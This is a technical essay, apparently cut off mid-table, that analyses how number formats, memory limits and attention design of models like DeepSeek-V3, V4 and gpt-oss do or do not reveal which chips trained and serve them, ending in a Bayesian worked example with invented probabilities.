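The number format of a model's stored weights can mislead readers about which chips trained it. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained both of its open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, on H100s, which have no 4-bit circuits, and used 2.1 million H100-hours for the larger one. OpenAI introduced the 4-bit format MXFP4 in post-training, so both models store their expert weights in a format that might suggest Blackwell chips.

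OpenAI says it used MXFP4 to save memory. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, which would fill 234 GB in BF16, nearly all the memory of three H100s. About 114.7 billion of them are in the expert layers and take up 61 GB at 4.25 bits each. The remaining 2.1 billion take up 4 GB at 16 bits each. The total of 65 GB matches the file size OpenAI reports and fits on a single 80 GB chip.

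The smaller files also make the model faster for a single user, even on an H100. For each token, the chip reads about 5 GB of active weights instead of 10 GB, which takes 1.5 milliseconds instead of 3.1 at the H100's memory bandwidth. When a server handles many users at once, it reuses each weight for many tokens, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and the advantage shrinks.

The stored format doesn't determine how other people run the model either. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) tested the smaller model on one H100 in BF16.

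### DeepSeek-V3: FP8 arithmetic and a flaw in Hopper

DeepSeek-V3's number format does identify the chip generation. DeepSeek ran most of the model's large multiplications in FP8, on both the forward and backward passes, and kept sensitive parts such as attention and the router in higher precision. According to Zhao and colleagues, no earlier open-source large model had been trained in FP8. DeepSeek first tested the method on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters and found an accuracy loss of less than 0.25% relative to BF16.

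FP8 training rules out the Ascend 910C and Nvidia's A100, which is from the generation before Hopper. Blackwell also supports FP8, but Blackwell chips had barely begun to ship when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024.

DeepSeek also described problems that are specific to Hopper. Each result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. When a Hopper chip multiplies in FP8, it lines up 32 products at a time, keeps 13 binary digits after the leading digit and cuts off the rest. It also stores the running total with only 13 digits after the leading digit, whereas a standard 32-bit number has 23. A total between 4,096 and 8,192 can therefore change only in steps of 0.5, compared with about 0.0005 at full precision. In a test that summed 4,096 products at a time, DeepSeek found errors of up to nearly 2%.

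DeepSeek's solution was to move the partial sum out of the chip's matrix units after every 128 products and add it to a 32-bit total in the general-purpose cores. Those cores also had to apply the scales, because DeepSeek gave each row of 128 activations and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale, and Hopper's matrix units can't handle such fine-grained scales. Zhao and colleagues complain that moving the data back and forth reduces efficiency, and they point to Blackwell's support for microscaling as an example of the hardware they want.

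A developer that trained only on Blackwell would have had much less reason to build this workaround, so it is good evidence that the developer used Hopper chips, though not that they were H800s in particular.

An outsider could not have inferred V3's number format from the speed of the run. V3 averaged about 385 TFLOP/s per chip, which is below even the H800's BF16 peak. Without DeepSeek's description of its method, an outsider could have concluded that V3 was trained in BF16 at 39% utilization.

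### DeepSeek-V3.1: a format for chips that had not arrived

DeepSeek released V3.1 on August 21, 2025. In the model card, DeepSeek states that it trained the model with UE8M0 scales on weights and activations to make it compatible with microscaling formats. The weights and activations themselves are ordinary FP8 numbers, and only their scales use UE8M0.

The company then explained its choice in a WeChat comment, saying that the format "is designed for the upcoming next-generation domestic chips", as translated in Geopolitechs' *A Single Sentence From DeepSeek Sends Chinese Chip Stocks Soaring*. Investors took this as very good news for Chinese chip makers. Fortune (2025) described the move as part of a drive to rely less on Nvidia, but Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) argued that markets had misunderstood the comment and interpreted it as a push for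 chip makers to support the format.

On either reading, the comment is about future chips and is not evidence that DeepSeek trained V3.1 on Chinese ones. Huawei's best chip at the time, the 910C, had no FP8 arithmetic, and the first Ascend 950 was not due until 2026. DeepSeek did not name a vendor, so it may have meant another company's chips.

DeepSeek could easily have used UE8M0 scales on its H800s. These scales are powers of two, which any chip can multiply by, so a Hopper chip can apply them in the same way it applied V3's scales. V3 had already used power-of-two scales for some of its activations. UE8M0 scales do lose some precision. If the ideal scale for a group is 0.010, the closest UE8M0 values are 1/128 (0.0078) and 1/64 (0.0156).

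The old cluster could also have handled the amount of training. DeepSeek built V3.1's base model by further training V3's base model on 839 billion tokens of long documents. At V3's original pace, this would take 2,048 H800s about three days. Attention takes more computation in long documents, so the training might have taken a week or two.

### DeepSeek-V4: FP4 added after pretraining

DeepSeek's released V4 models store their expert weights in MXFP4 and most other weights in FP8. Commentators have cited the FP4 weights in the dispute over V4's training hardware, but *DeepSeek-V4* states that the company introduced FP4 during post-training. The published files support this. SemiAnalysis lists the base models, saved before post-training, as a mix of FP8 and higher-precision formats, and only the finished models as a mix of FP4 and FP8.

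DeepSeek used a method called quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model can adapt to the rounding. It works in four steps:

1. The chips keep a precise 32-bit master copy of each expert weight.
2. They round the copy to FP4.
3. They convert the FP4 value to FP8 and do all the multiplication in FP8.
4. They use the resulting gradients to update the 32-bit master copy.

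Converting weights from FP4 to FP8 usually loses nothing. An FP8 block of 128 × 128 weights contains 512 MXFP4 groups of 32 weights, each with its own scale. Suppose one group has a scale of 1/64 and another has 1/256, while the whole block uses 1/256. A 3 in the first group becomes 12 and a 3 in the second stays 3, and FP8 can represent both exactly. The ranges of the two formats allow this as long as the largest scale in a block is at most 2^14 (about 16,000) times the smallest. DeepSeek checked that V4's weights meet its condition for lossless conversion. It could therefore reuse its FP8 training software unchanged, and these training steps needed no 4-bit circuits.

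DeepSeek did use the actual FP4 weights to generate text, both for users and during reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which the model learns from its own answers. Here too, the main gain is in memory. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that, on existing hardware, multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations runs at the same peak rate as multiplying FP8 by FP8. Future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

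The indexer is better evidence that DeepSeek was considering chips with 4-bit circuits. It selects which earlier passages V4's attention looks at, and it multiplies FP4 numbers by FP4 numbers when generating text. DeepSeek says this speeds up the scoring of passages in long texts. On a Hopper chip, FP4 would reduce memory traffic, but the arithmetic would run no faster than in FP8. On a Blackwell chip or an Ascend 950, the arithmetic could also run faster. This suggests that DeepSeek expected to run V4 on such chips, or already did. It is weak evidence about pretraining, because DeepSeek added the indexer's FP4 arithmetic at the same late stage as the FP4 expert weights.

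Some of DeepSeek's code points the same way. On Blackwell, LMSYS uses DeepSeek's published routine for expert layers to multiply FP8 activations by FP4 weights. Someone presumably tested that routine on Blackwell chips, but a few rented ones would have been enough. V4 doesn't need Blackwell to run, since LMSYS served V4-Flash on four H200s and its software also supports AMD chips.

In its technical report on V4.1-Flash, a newer model, DeepSeek (2026) explains that it had chosen MXFP4 to support as many hardware platforms as possible, even though other 4-bit formats had been more accurate in its experiments. A company that planned to run its models only on Nvidia chips would have had little reason to accept that loss of accuracy, so the choice is good evidence that DeepSeek expected V4 to run on other chips too, whether its own or its users'.

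An outsider could easily mistake the key-value cache format of V4.1-Flash for a sign of Blackwell. V4 stored most of its cache in FP8, but V4.1-Flash stores the main part in a 4-bit format modeled on NVFP4, with one FP8 scale for every 16 numbers. The chip converts these numbers to another format before multiplying them, so it doesn't need native support for the 4-bit format. DeepSeek could pick a more accurate format because the cache only had to save memory.

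Anyone can also convert a model after its release. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) published an NVFP4 version of V4-Flash that it had converted from DeepSeek's weights with its own software. That version is evidence of which chips Nvidia wants people to run the model on, but not of how DeepSeek trained it.

### What each use of a format supports

The most useful test is whether a chip without native support for a format would get the same benefit from it. Almost any chip can use a format to shrink files or the cache, so that use reveals little about the hardware. Faster multiplication requires circuits built for the format, so a format used for that purpose is stronger evidence of the chip generation. The term "FP4 training" is ambiguous because it can refer to quantization-aware training, in which the chip may do all its multiplication in FP8 or BF16.

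| Evidence | Chips used for training | Chips used for serving | Chips the developer expects to have or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining arithmetic in a low-bit format | Strong evidence for a generation with native support | Weak | Weak |
| Low-bit weights from the developer | Very weak | Weak, since older chips can convert them | Moderate if the developer gave up accuracy for compatibility |
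| Low-bit arithmetic when running the model | Weak | Moderate to strong if the developer reports a speedup from the arithmetic | Moderate |
| Low-bit key-value cache | Very weak | Weak | Weak |
| UE8M0 scales in FP8 training | Evidence for FP8 support, but not for a particular vendor | Weak | Strong if the developer states its purpose, otherwise weak |
| Another company's conversion | None | Evidence only about that company's intended users | None |

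## Reading memory limits from model size and attention design

Chip memory also limits a model's design, so the model's size, how the developer splits it across chips and how the developer saves memory could all be clues to the hardware. Training and serving need to be considered separately because a training chip holds several numbers for every parameter, while a serving chip holds just the weights and the key-value cache.

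### What has to fit during training

*Memory*, an online case study of Hopper chips, works out how DeepSeek-V3 fits on 2,048 chips with 80 GB each. Every parameter needs 14 bytes:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total for 671 billion parameters (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in BF16 | 2 | 1,342 |
| Gradients in 32 bits | 4 | 2,684 |
| Optimizer state | 8 | 5,368 |
| Total | 14 | 9,394 |

The optimizer turns gradients into changes to the weights. For each weight, the optimizer state consists of a 32-bit copy and two 16-bit running averages based on past gradients. The chips also have to keep activations from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

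Even without activations, 9,394 GB would fill 118 chips. The whole cluster has about 164,000 GB, but data parallelism uses much of that to keep several copies of the model. Expert parallelism alone wouldn't make the model fit. If DeepSeek had only divided the experts among 64 chips, each chip would hold about 10 billion expert parameters plus all 17 billion parameters outside the experts. Their weights and gradients would take 160 GB, more than one chip can hold.

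The case study therefore also divides the layers into eight pipeline stages, which leaves about 3.3 billion parameters per chip. The weights and gradients take 20 GB per chip. The copies of the model can split the optimizer state, so it adds only about 3 GB per chip.

Activations are the larger problem, because a pipeline works on many portions of text at once. DeepSeek discarded results that were easy to recompute, stored many of the others in FP8, and used an unusual 12-bit format for the output of attention. With these savings, *Memory* estimates that about 19 GB per chip remains for communication buffers and other overhead, which implies that the activations take roughly 40 GB.

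By a rough calculation, the 12-bit format saved only about 2 GB per chip compared with BF16. A developer with 141 GB H200s would have had little reason to use it, so the format is evidence for a chip with about 80 GB. This evidence doesn't distinguish the H800 from the H100, because both have the same amount of memory.

The format of the weights during training can also be a clue. On Hopper, keeping them in FP8 saves no memory, because the chip needs a second copy with rows and columns swapped, and two 8-bit copies take as much space as one in BF16. Blackwell can use a single copy, so a developer's report of saving memory with FP8 weights would suggest Blackwell over Hopper.

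### How latent attention shrinks the cache

Once trained, V3 takes up 671 GB at eight bits per weight. That is too much for a server with eight H800s, which has 640 GB, but it leaves 457 GB free on a server with eight H200s. The number of users that can share the free memory depends on the size of each user's key-value cache.

The cache comes from attention, the part of each layer in which a token draws on earlier tokens. A layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For every token, each head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the head multiplies that token's query by each earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. It then averages the earlier tokens' values, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Earlier tokens' keys and values don't change, so the chip stores them in the cache instead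 of recomputing them.

V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece, excluding position information. Storing them all would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer, or 4 MB per token across 61 layers in BF16. One 128,000-token conversation would take 512 GB.

DeepSeek's solution, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version of the keys and values that all the heads share. Meng and Pan (2026) give the equations in *GQLA*. A learned table of weights converts each token's roughly 7,000 numbers into a list of 512 numbers called the latent, c. Each head has two more tables, K and V, that expand the latent into the head's own key, Kc, and value, Vc. A separate key of 64 numbers, also shared by all heads, carries the token's position. The cache holds these 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each layer.

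That comes to 1,152 bytes per layer and 70 KB per token for the whole model, 57 times less than storing every key and value. The 128,000-token conversation now needs 9 GB. Many other models save memory by letting groups of heads share keys and values, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that with this method Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B still needs 328 KB per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB.

The chip doesn't have to expand the latents again when it generates text. A head's score for an earlier token is its query q times the key Kc, and the order of multiplication can change:

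qᵀ(Kc) = (Kᵀq)ᵀc

The head can therefore apply its table K to the query once and compare the result with every stored latent directly. It can also average the latents first and apply V once at the end. But this takes 3.4 times as much arithmetic for each earlier token, because the head now works with 576 numbers for the score and 512 for the average, instead of 192 and 128.

### Does V3's number of heads fit only the H800?

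All 128 heads use the same stored latent, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads. Attention in each layer takes 2 × 128 × (576 + 512) = 278,528 operations per earlier token, where the factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition. The chip reads 1,152 bytes for each of those tokens, so it does about 242 operations per byte. Half as many heads would halve that ratio.

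A chip is well balanced for this work if its arithmetic rate divided by its memory bandwidth is also about 242. Arithmetic limits speed below that ratio, and memory bandwidth limits it above. The H800's ratio in BF16 is 295 (989 TFLOP/s divided by 3.35 TB/s).

According to *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI's technical report on the model of the same name, V3's number of attention heads was "selected according to the roofline of H800" and is inappropriate for other hardware. The roofline here means the chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth. *GLM-5* cites Zhao and colleagues for this, but their explanation of latent attention covers shrinking the cache, not how DeepSeek chose the number of heads.

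The Chinese developer StepFun had published a similar calculation in *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025). StepFun assumed an 8-bit cache and counted 576 numbers for both attention steps, which gives 512 operations per byte. In FP8, the H800 can perform 591 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the H20 can perform 74.

DeepSeek's *20250422 new kernel deep dive* (2025) contains an even closer match. In DeepSeek's tests, the H800 slowed under load to about 865 TFLOP/s. DeepSeek calculates that, at that rate, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at ½ × 865/3.35 ≈ 128 heads, the number V3 uses. However, DeepSeek wrote this four months after releasing V3, and the calculation takes the 128 heads as given. Engineers also often choose powers of two, so the exact match could be a coincidence.

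Other chips match V3 about as well as the H800 does. The table below uses BF16 for both the cache and the arithmetic. In the last column, 1 means arithmetic and reading the cache take equally long.

| Chip | Peak operations per byte of memory bandwidth | V3's arithmetic time divided by its reading time |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 295 | 0.8 |
| H200 | 206 | 1.2 |
| H20 | 37 | 6.5 |
| B200 | 281 | 0.9 |
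| GB200 | 313 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 235 | 1.0 |
| A800 | 156 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 910B | 175 | 1.4 |

Huawei's 910C is the best match. The number of attention heads gives an outsider no reason to infer the H800 rather than the 910C, the H100 or Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

V3 is a poor match for the H20, though. To generate one token after 8,192 earlier ones, V3 has to read 576 MB of cache and perform 139 billion operations on it. At peak rates, an H800 needs 0.17 milliseconds to read the cache and 0.14 for the arithmetic. An H20 needs 0.14 milliseconds to read the cache but 0.94 for the arithmetic.

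Meng and Pan confirmed this on an H800 and an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory. They timed one layer of V3-style attention for 128 users with 8,192 tokens each. The H800 processed 261,000 queries per second and the H20-3e only 47,000. They also tested a variant in which groups of heads share expanded keys and values, so that the chip reads more data and computes less. The variant was slower than V3-style attention on the H800, at 75,000 queries per second, but faster on the H20-3e, at 101,000.

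Attention design also affects which chip is cheapest. StepFun estimated the cost of attention at rental prices of $2 an hour for an H800 and $0.80 for an H20. For V3 with 8,192 tokens of context, it put the cost per million generated tokens at $0.054 on H800s and $0.128 on H20s. For Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, which does much less arithmetic per byte, H20s were cheaper, at $0.054 compared with $0.135 on H800s.

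StepFun also found V3's attention about twice as expensive on the A800, an older Nvidia chip, and on Huawei's 910B. Part of that gap arises because StepFun assumed an 8-bit cache, while neither chip has FP8 arithmetic and both would have to compute in 16 bits. With a 16-bit cache, arithmetic takes only about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as reading, as in the table. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) modeled two ways for software to run the same attention and found that one had an advantage on chips with limited arithmetic.

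The number of heads is mainly a clue to which chips a developer uses to serve the model. During training, the model expands the latents into ordinary keys and values, so a developer can trade the number of heads against their width with little effect on training computation. Zhipu AI cut the number of heads in GLM-5 by a third and widened each from 192 to 256 numbers. *GLM-5* reports that this left the training computation unchanged and reduced the computation for generating text. GLM-5's 64 heads need about 121 operations per byte, which suits chips with less computing power. Zhipu adapted the model to seven families of Chinese chips.

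V3's 128 heads are good evidence that DeepSeek doesn't serve the model on H20s. This is correct, since DeepSeek uses H800s, but the head count alone doesn't identify that chip.

### A formula that put Chinese models below a trillion parameters

In *Small by Design or by Default?* (March 2026), a newsletter author who signs as Jason argued that the memory of the chips serving Chinese models limited their size. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 had between 397 billion and a trillion parameters. Jason attributed this ceiling to the best server Chinese developers could legally buy, which had eight H200s.

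The argument divides a mixture-of-experts model with P parameters into two parts. The experts can be split among N chips. The remaining layers, such as attention, process every token, and Jason assumed that each chip needs a full copy of them. If these shared layers make up a fraction d of the model and each parameter takes one byte, a chip with memory M has to satisfy:

dP + (1 − d)P/N ≤ M, so P_max = M / (d + (1 − d)/N).

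With M = 141 GB, d = 0.05 and N = 8, the denominator is 0.169 and the limit is about 836 billion parameters. Jason lowered this to about 600 billion, a reserve of about 30%, to leave room for the cache and other working memory. But the essay gives the usual reserve as 40–50%, which would leave 420 to 500 billion.

A month later, DeepSeek released V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters. In July, Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. That is more than three times the formula's limit before any reserve.

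The formula had already failed for older models. V3.2 and GLM-5 exceed 600 billion parameters, and Kimi K2.5 exceeds 836 billion. V3 dates from December 2024, a year before the US allowed exports of the H200 to China. DeepSeek served V3 on H800s. For the H800's 80 GB of memory, the formula gives a limit of 474 billion parameters, below V3's 671 billion.

#### Copies of the shared layers

Jason overestimated d, the share of a model that each chip has to copy, by setting it roughly equal to the share of active parameters. Active parameters include the experts that the router picks for each token. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, and each token uses 6 of 384 experts, or 1/64 of the expert parameters. If the experts hold E parameters and the shared layers hold S, then S + E = 1,600 billion and S + E/64 = 49 billion. S is therefore about 24 billion, so d is only 1.5%.

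Developers can also split the shared layers across chips instead of copying them to each one. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) estimates how long 16 H20s would take to read memory for one step of a V3-size model, with 64 users at 8,192 tokens each. If each chip has its own copy of the shared layers, reading the weights takes 14.7 milliseconds and reading the cache takes 0.6. Splitting the layers reduces the time for the weights to 10.5 milliseconds but raises the time for the cache to 9.2, because all heads use the same latents, so every chip needs the entire cache. Copying is faster in this example, but a developer with little memory and few users could choose to split.

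The copies are not the main reason the formula failed. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, so V4-Pro would not fit at one byte per parameter even without the copies.

#### Four-bit weights

Storing the experts in four bits makes a much bigger difference. Jason applied this saving only to Nvidia's GB300, but older chips can also store 4-bit weights. The table shows how the limit changes when the experts take 4.25 bits per parameter and the shared layers take eight.

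| Assumptions | Largest model whose weights fit (billion parameters) |
|---|---|
| Eight H200s, 8-bit weights, 5% copied (Jason) | 836 |
| Eight H200s, 8-bit weights, 1.5% copied | 1,021 |
| Eight H200s, 8-bit weights, nothing copied | 1,128 |
| Eight H200s, 4-bit experts, 1.5% copied | 1,750 |
| Sixteen H200s, 4-bit experts, 1.5% copied | 2,960 |

V4-Pro therefore fits on the server, though Jason thought it would not. Its weights take about 129 GB per chip, which leaves 12 GB per chip, or nearly 100 GB across the server. That is little room by V3's standards, but DeepSeek also shrank the cache. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's. If V3.2 needs 70 KB per token, as V3 does, V4-Pro needs about 7 GB for a million tokens. The server could then hold about a dozen conversations of that length, or fewer depending on how much other working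 memory the chips need.

#### Serving across servers and from abroad

Kimi K3 would not fit on a server with eight H200s even at four bits per weight, since its weights alone would take almost 1,500 GB. It needs at least two such servers, or chips with more memory.

Chinese developers already served models this way. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* reports that DeepSeek's standard unit for generating text with V3 has 320 chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that DeepSeek processes prompts on units of 32 H800s across four servers. Each of these chips holds one shared expert and nine of the 256 routed experts in each layer, with some experts duplicated across chips. By a rough calculation, the weights on each chip take up about 40 GB, half its memory.

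Jason considered this option and estimated that nine H200 servers could handle 1.3 trillion parameters and 18 servers perhaps 1.6 trillion. V4-Pro is at that higher limit, but Kimi K3 is 75% above it. Jason also expected slow networks to make such large groups unattractive. The essay puts the communication time per layer at 1,791 microseconds across nine H200 servers, compared with 6.9 microseconds on a rack of GB200s. Communication takes 260 times as long on the H200 servers, although their links are only 18 times slower.

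A developer could also get around the limit by renting chips abroad to serve its models, at least for foreign customers. Jason accepted that Chinese developers could train on rented chips but assumed they would have to serve their models from chips in China. V4-Pro's size isn't evidence that DeepSeek rented chips abroad for serving, because the model fits on hardware that China could import.

### What a model's size can still show

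Jason's broader point, that serving costs can limit a model's size more than training does, is still plausible. Training computation depends mostly on active parameters, so extra experts add fairly little. At V3's 14 bytes per parameter, V4-Pro's weights, gradients and optimizer state would take 22,400 GB, the memory of 280 chips with 80 GB each. DeepSeek trained V3 on seven times as many chips. But when serving the model, each group of chips has to hold all the experts to answer even one user, and the developer pays for that memory for as long as it offers the model.

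But developers can change their minds about how much they are willing to pay. Jason cited a Moonshot investor survey as evidence that the company would not scale up its next model aggressively. Four months later, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced a model almost three times the size of Kimi K2.5. Zhang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* that a company representative told the Global Times that larger parameter counts can raise the upper limit of capability.

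Total size is also a poor guide to the cost of serving. StepFun calculates that Alibaba's Qwen3 32B costs more per generated token than V3, which has 21 times as many parameters, because Qwen's cache is almost four times as large. The attention design is therefore better evidence than the parameter count of which chips a developer uses to serve a model.

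## Weighing the clues together: the case of DeepSeek-V4

Clues about hardware are hard to combine mainly because the same design choice can have several causes. DeepSeek-V4 may be efficient because DeepSeek lacked better chips, which is how people often explain efficient Chinese models. But DeepSeek had at least five other possible reasons to make the model efficient, and each could have led to some of the same features. A feature is evidence of chip scarcity only if scarcity makes it more likely than the other reasons do.

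### Other reasons for an efficient design

Every developer wants cheaper serving, even those with plenty of chips. An outsider can distinguish this motive from a shortage of training chips by checking whether a feature saves resources during pretraining. V3's communication schedule did, but V4's FP4 weights did not because DeepSeek introduced them after pretraining.

A shortage of serving chips is harder to tell apart from ordinary cost-cutting, since both push a developer to make its model cheap to run. But a developer has to ration access among paying customers only if it is short of chips. According to Eastmoney's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026), DeepSeek explained on its API page that a lack of high-end computing power limited how much V4-Pro it could serve. DeepSeek expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume in the second half of 2026.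 This is good evidence that DeepSeek was short of serving chips, but it doesn't show which chips it used for pretraining.

V4's new attention design probably has more to do with handling long inputs than with stretching a small supply of chips. If DeepSeek's aim was to handle a million tokens, the design should save a lot of arithmetic on long inputs and little or none on short ones. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 needs. For short inputs, most of the arithmetic comes from the active parameters, and V4-Pro has a third more of those than V3.2, so it needs more arithmetic per token. A developer that mainly wanted to stretch its chips would have wanted savings on short inputs too. V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters and needs relatively little arithmetic at any length, so its size fits either explanation.

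DeepSeek also had its own successful V3 design to copy. V4 keeps V3's basic mixture-of-experts structure and many of its settings, and builds on its training software. The features DeepSeek carried over are at most evidence about the H800s it used in 2024. Changes are more informative, especially where keeping the old setting would have been easier. For example, DeepSeek dropped V3's limit on how many servers each token could be sent to, which a developer whose main problem was slow links would have been unlikely to do.

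DeepSeek's choices for V4 suggest that it wanted the model to run on several makers' chips, though the evidence is mixed. For V3, DeepSeek programmed the communication cores in PTX, which works only on Nvidia chips. For V4, it wrote most of its specialised routines in TileLang, an open-source language that can support chips from different makers. It also accepted the lower accuracy of MXFP4 so that more hardware could run the model. However, DeepSeek's stated reason in April for using TileLang was to save its engineers' time while keeping the code fast, and it wrote MegaMoE, the routine for expert layers that it published with V4, in Nvidia's CUDA.

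Other design choices, such as multiplying FP4 weights by FP8 activations, give their full benefit only on chips that don't exist yet. A future speedup doesn't ease a current shortage, but designing for one makes sense for a developer that expects new hardware. Delivery dates can help confirm this motive. In September 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter.

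Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, provided much better evidence of a hardware limit. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examined its LongCat 2.0 model, which Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan disclosed that these chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. It also developed a way to split a 135-billion-parameter block of the model across chips. Cunningham therefore ruled out the Ascend 910C and the 950 series, which have at least 112 GB each, and concluded that Meituan had probably used 64 GB chips such as the Ascend 910B. This inference is strong because Meituan named the limit and described a workaround, whereas an efficient design alone would not support it.

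### Three readings of the same release

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, and observers drew three different conclusions about its chips.

Some thought the FP4 weights suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwell chips. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* had already argued that DeepSeek's priorities "line up with Blackwell's biggest strengths", because it planned to use more computing power for pretraining. Almost every developer wants more computing power, so that plan is weak evidence for any particular chip. The FP4 weights are only slightly better evidence, since DeepSeek could have produced them on Hopper chips.

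Others concluded that DeepSeek had designed V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Three days after the release, the newsletter FUNDA's *Deep|DeepSeek V4* (2026) described the model as deeply customized for non-Nvidia chips, most notably Ascend. FUNDA explained that Ascend chips do best with large, regular multiplications and struggle with complicated attention and many small operations. But V4 is a poor match for those strengths. It combines two kinds of compressed attention, and DeepSeek says the architecture would have required hundreds of small operations if its engineers had not merged most of them into larger routines.

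V4 also worked well on Nvidia chips from the start. SemiAnalysis found that the two main open-source programs for serving models supported V4-Pro on Nvidia hardware at release. Most of the advertised setups for newer chips such as the B200 and B300 worked without major problems. DeepSeek may well have put a lot of effort into supporting Ascend, but it did not neglect Nvidia's chips to do so.

Some news outlets reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Ascend. Fortune (2026) attributed this claim to DeepSeek, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training on Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical report does not name the training chip. According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei made a narrower claim at the launch, saying that its whole line of Ascend SuperNode systems was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference.

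The third conclusion was that the release settled neither question. 4o4-ai, summarizing an analysis by the technology news site The Register, said the release gave the least detail about Huawei. It noted that DeepSeek says only that it validated its expert-parallel scheme on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. That test is not evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on either.

This was the most accurate of the three readings, but the technical report contains a better clue to the chip's maker. To make training reproducible, DeepSeek changed how the backward pass adds up gradients and gave each streaming multiprocessor its own memory buffer. The backward pass happens only in training, and "streaming multiprocessor" is Nvidia's name for its processor cores. Huawei's chips are organised differently. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes separate "cube" and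 "vector" cores in the Ascend 950. DeepSeek also checked its TileLang routines against hand-written CUDA versions and wanted the results to match to the last bit.

This code is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Nvidia chips, though it doesn't show whether those chips were Hopper or Blackwell. DeepSeek's engineers could have written the code on Nvidia chips and then adapted it for a training run on Ascend, but they would probably have mentioned such a large change in a report that covers their training software in detail.

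### A worked example with invented probabilities

Likelihood ratios make it possible to combine clues like these. The calculation starts with the odds before looking at the design and multiplies them by the ratio for each clue:

final odds = starting odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

All the probabilities below are illustrative. They are guesses that show how the arithmetic works, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

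Suppose DeepSeek pretrained V4 mainly on Hopper, Blackwell or Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The Ascend 950 series almost certainly arrived too late for a model released in April 2026. We might give Hopper a prior probability of 60%, since DeepSeek already had Hopper chips and software that ran well on them. Blackwell might get 30%, because export rules made these chips hard to get but DeepSeek could have rented or smuggled them. That leaves 10% for the 910C.

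That leaves 10% for the 910C. Meituan's LongCat suggests that a large pretraining run on Chinese chips was possible by 2026. But Tom's Hardware recounts August 2025 reports that Huawei's servers could not handle training R2, DeepSeek's planned reasoning model, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

#### Counting one cause three times

The starting odds of Blackwell to Hopper are 30 to 60, or 0.5. Someone who favors Blackwell could now list three clues from V4's number formats:

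- The expert weights are in FP4.
- The indexer, which selects passages for attention, multiplies in FP4.
- DeepSeek published a routine that multiplies FP4 weights on Blackwell chips.

Leaving Ascend aside, suppose each of the three clues is 1.5 times as likely if DeepSeek trained on Blackwell as if it trained on Hopper. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.5 by all three ratios gives 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.7, which raises the probability of Blackwell from 33% to 63%.

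This calculation is wrong if the three features have a common cause. DeepSeek may have adopted all three because it decided that V4 should run well on chips with 4-bit circuits. Suppose there was a 60% chance of that decision if DeepSeek trained on Blackwell and a 40% chance if it trained on Hopper. Suppose also that each feature had a 90% chance of appearing if DeepSeek made that decision, whichever chip it trained on, and no chance otherwise.

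Under these assumptions, each clue on its own has a ratio of (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9) = 1.5, as before. The probability of seeing all three is 0.6 × 0.9³ = 0.44 if the training chip was Blackwell and 0.4 × 0.9³ = 0.29 if it was Hopper, so the ratio is still 1.5. The first clue shows that DeepSeek made the decision, so the other two add no evidence about the training chip. The correct odds are 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, or a 43% probability of Blackwell.

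The three features probably don't depend entirely on one decision, so the combined ratio should be between 1.5 and 3.4. One way to check how much the second clue adds is to imagine someone who already knows the first and is sure that DeepSeek trained on Hopper. If the second clue would hardly surprise them, it should barely change the odds.

#### Adding the other clues

The table extends the calculation to all three chips and adds other features of V4. Each number is the probability of seeing the feature if DeepSeek trained on that chip, given the features in the rows above it. The three FP4 features share one row, and the factor of 0.9³ is left out because it is the same for every chip.

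| | Hopper | Blackwell | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
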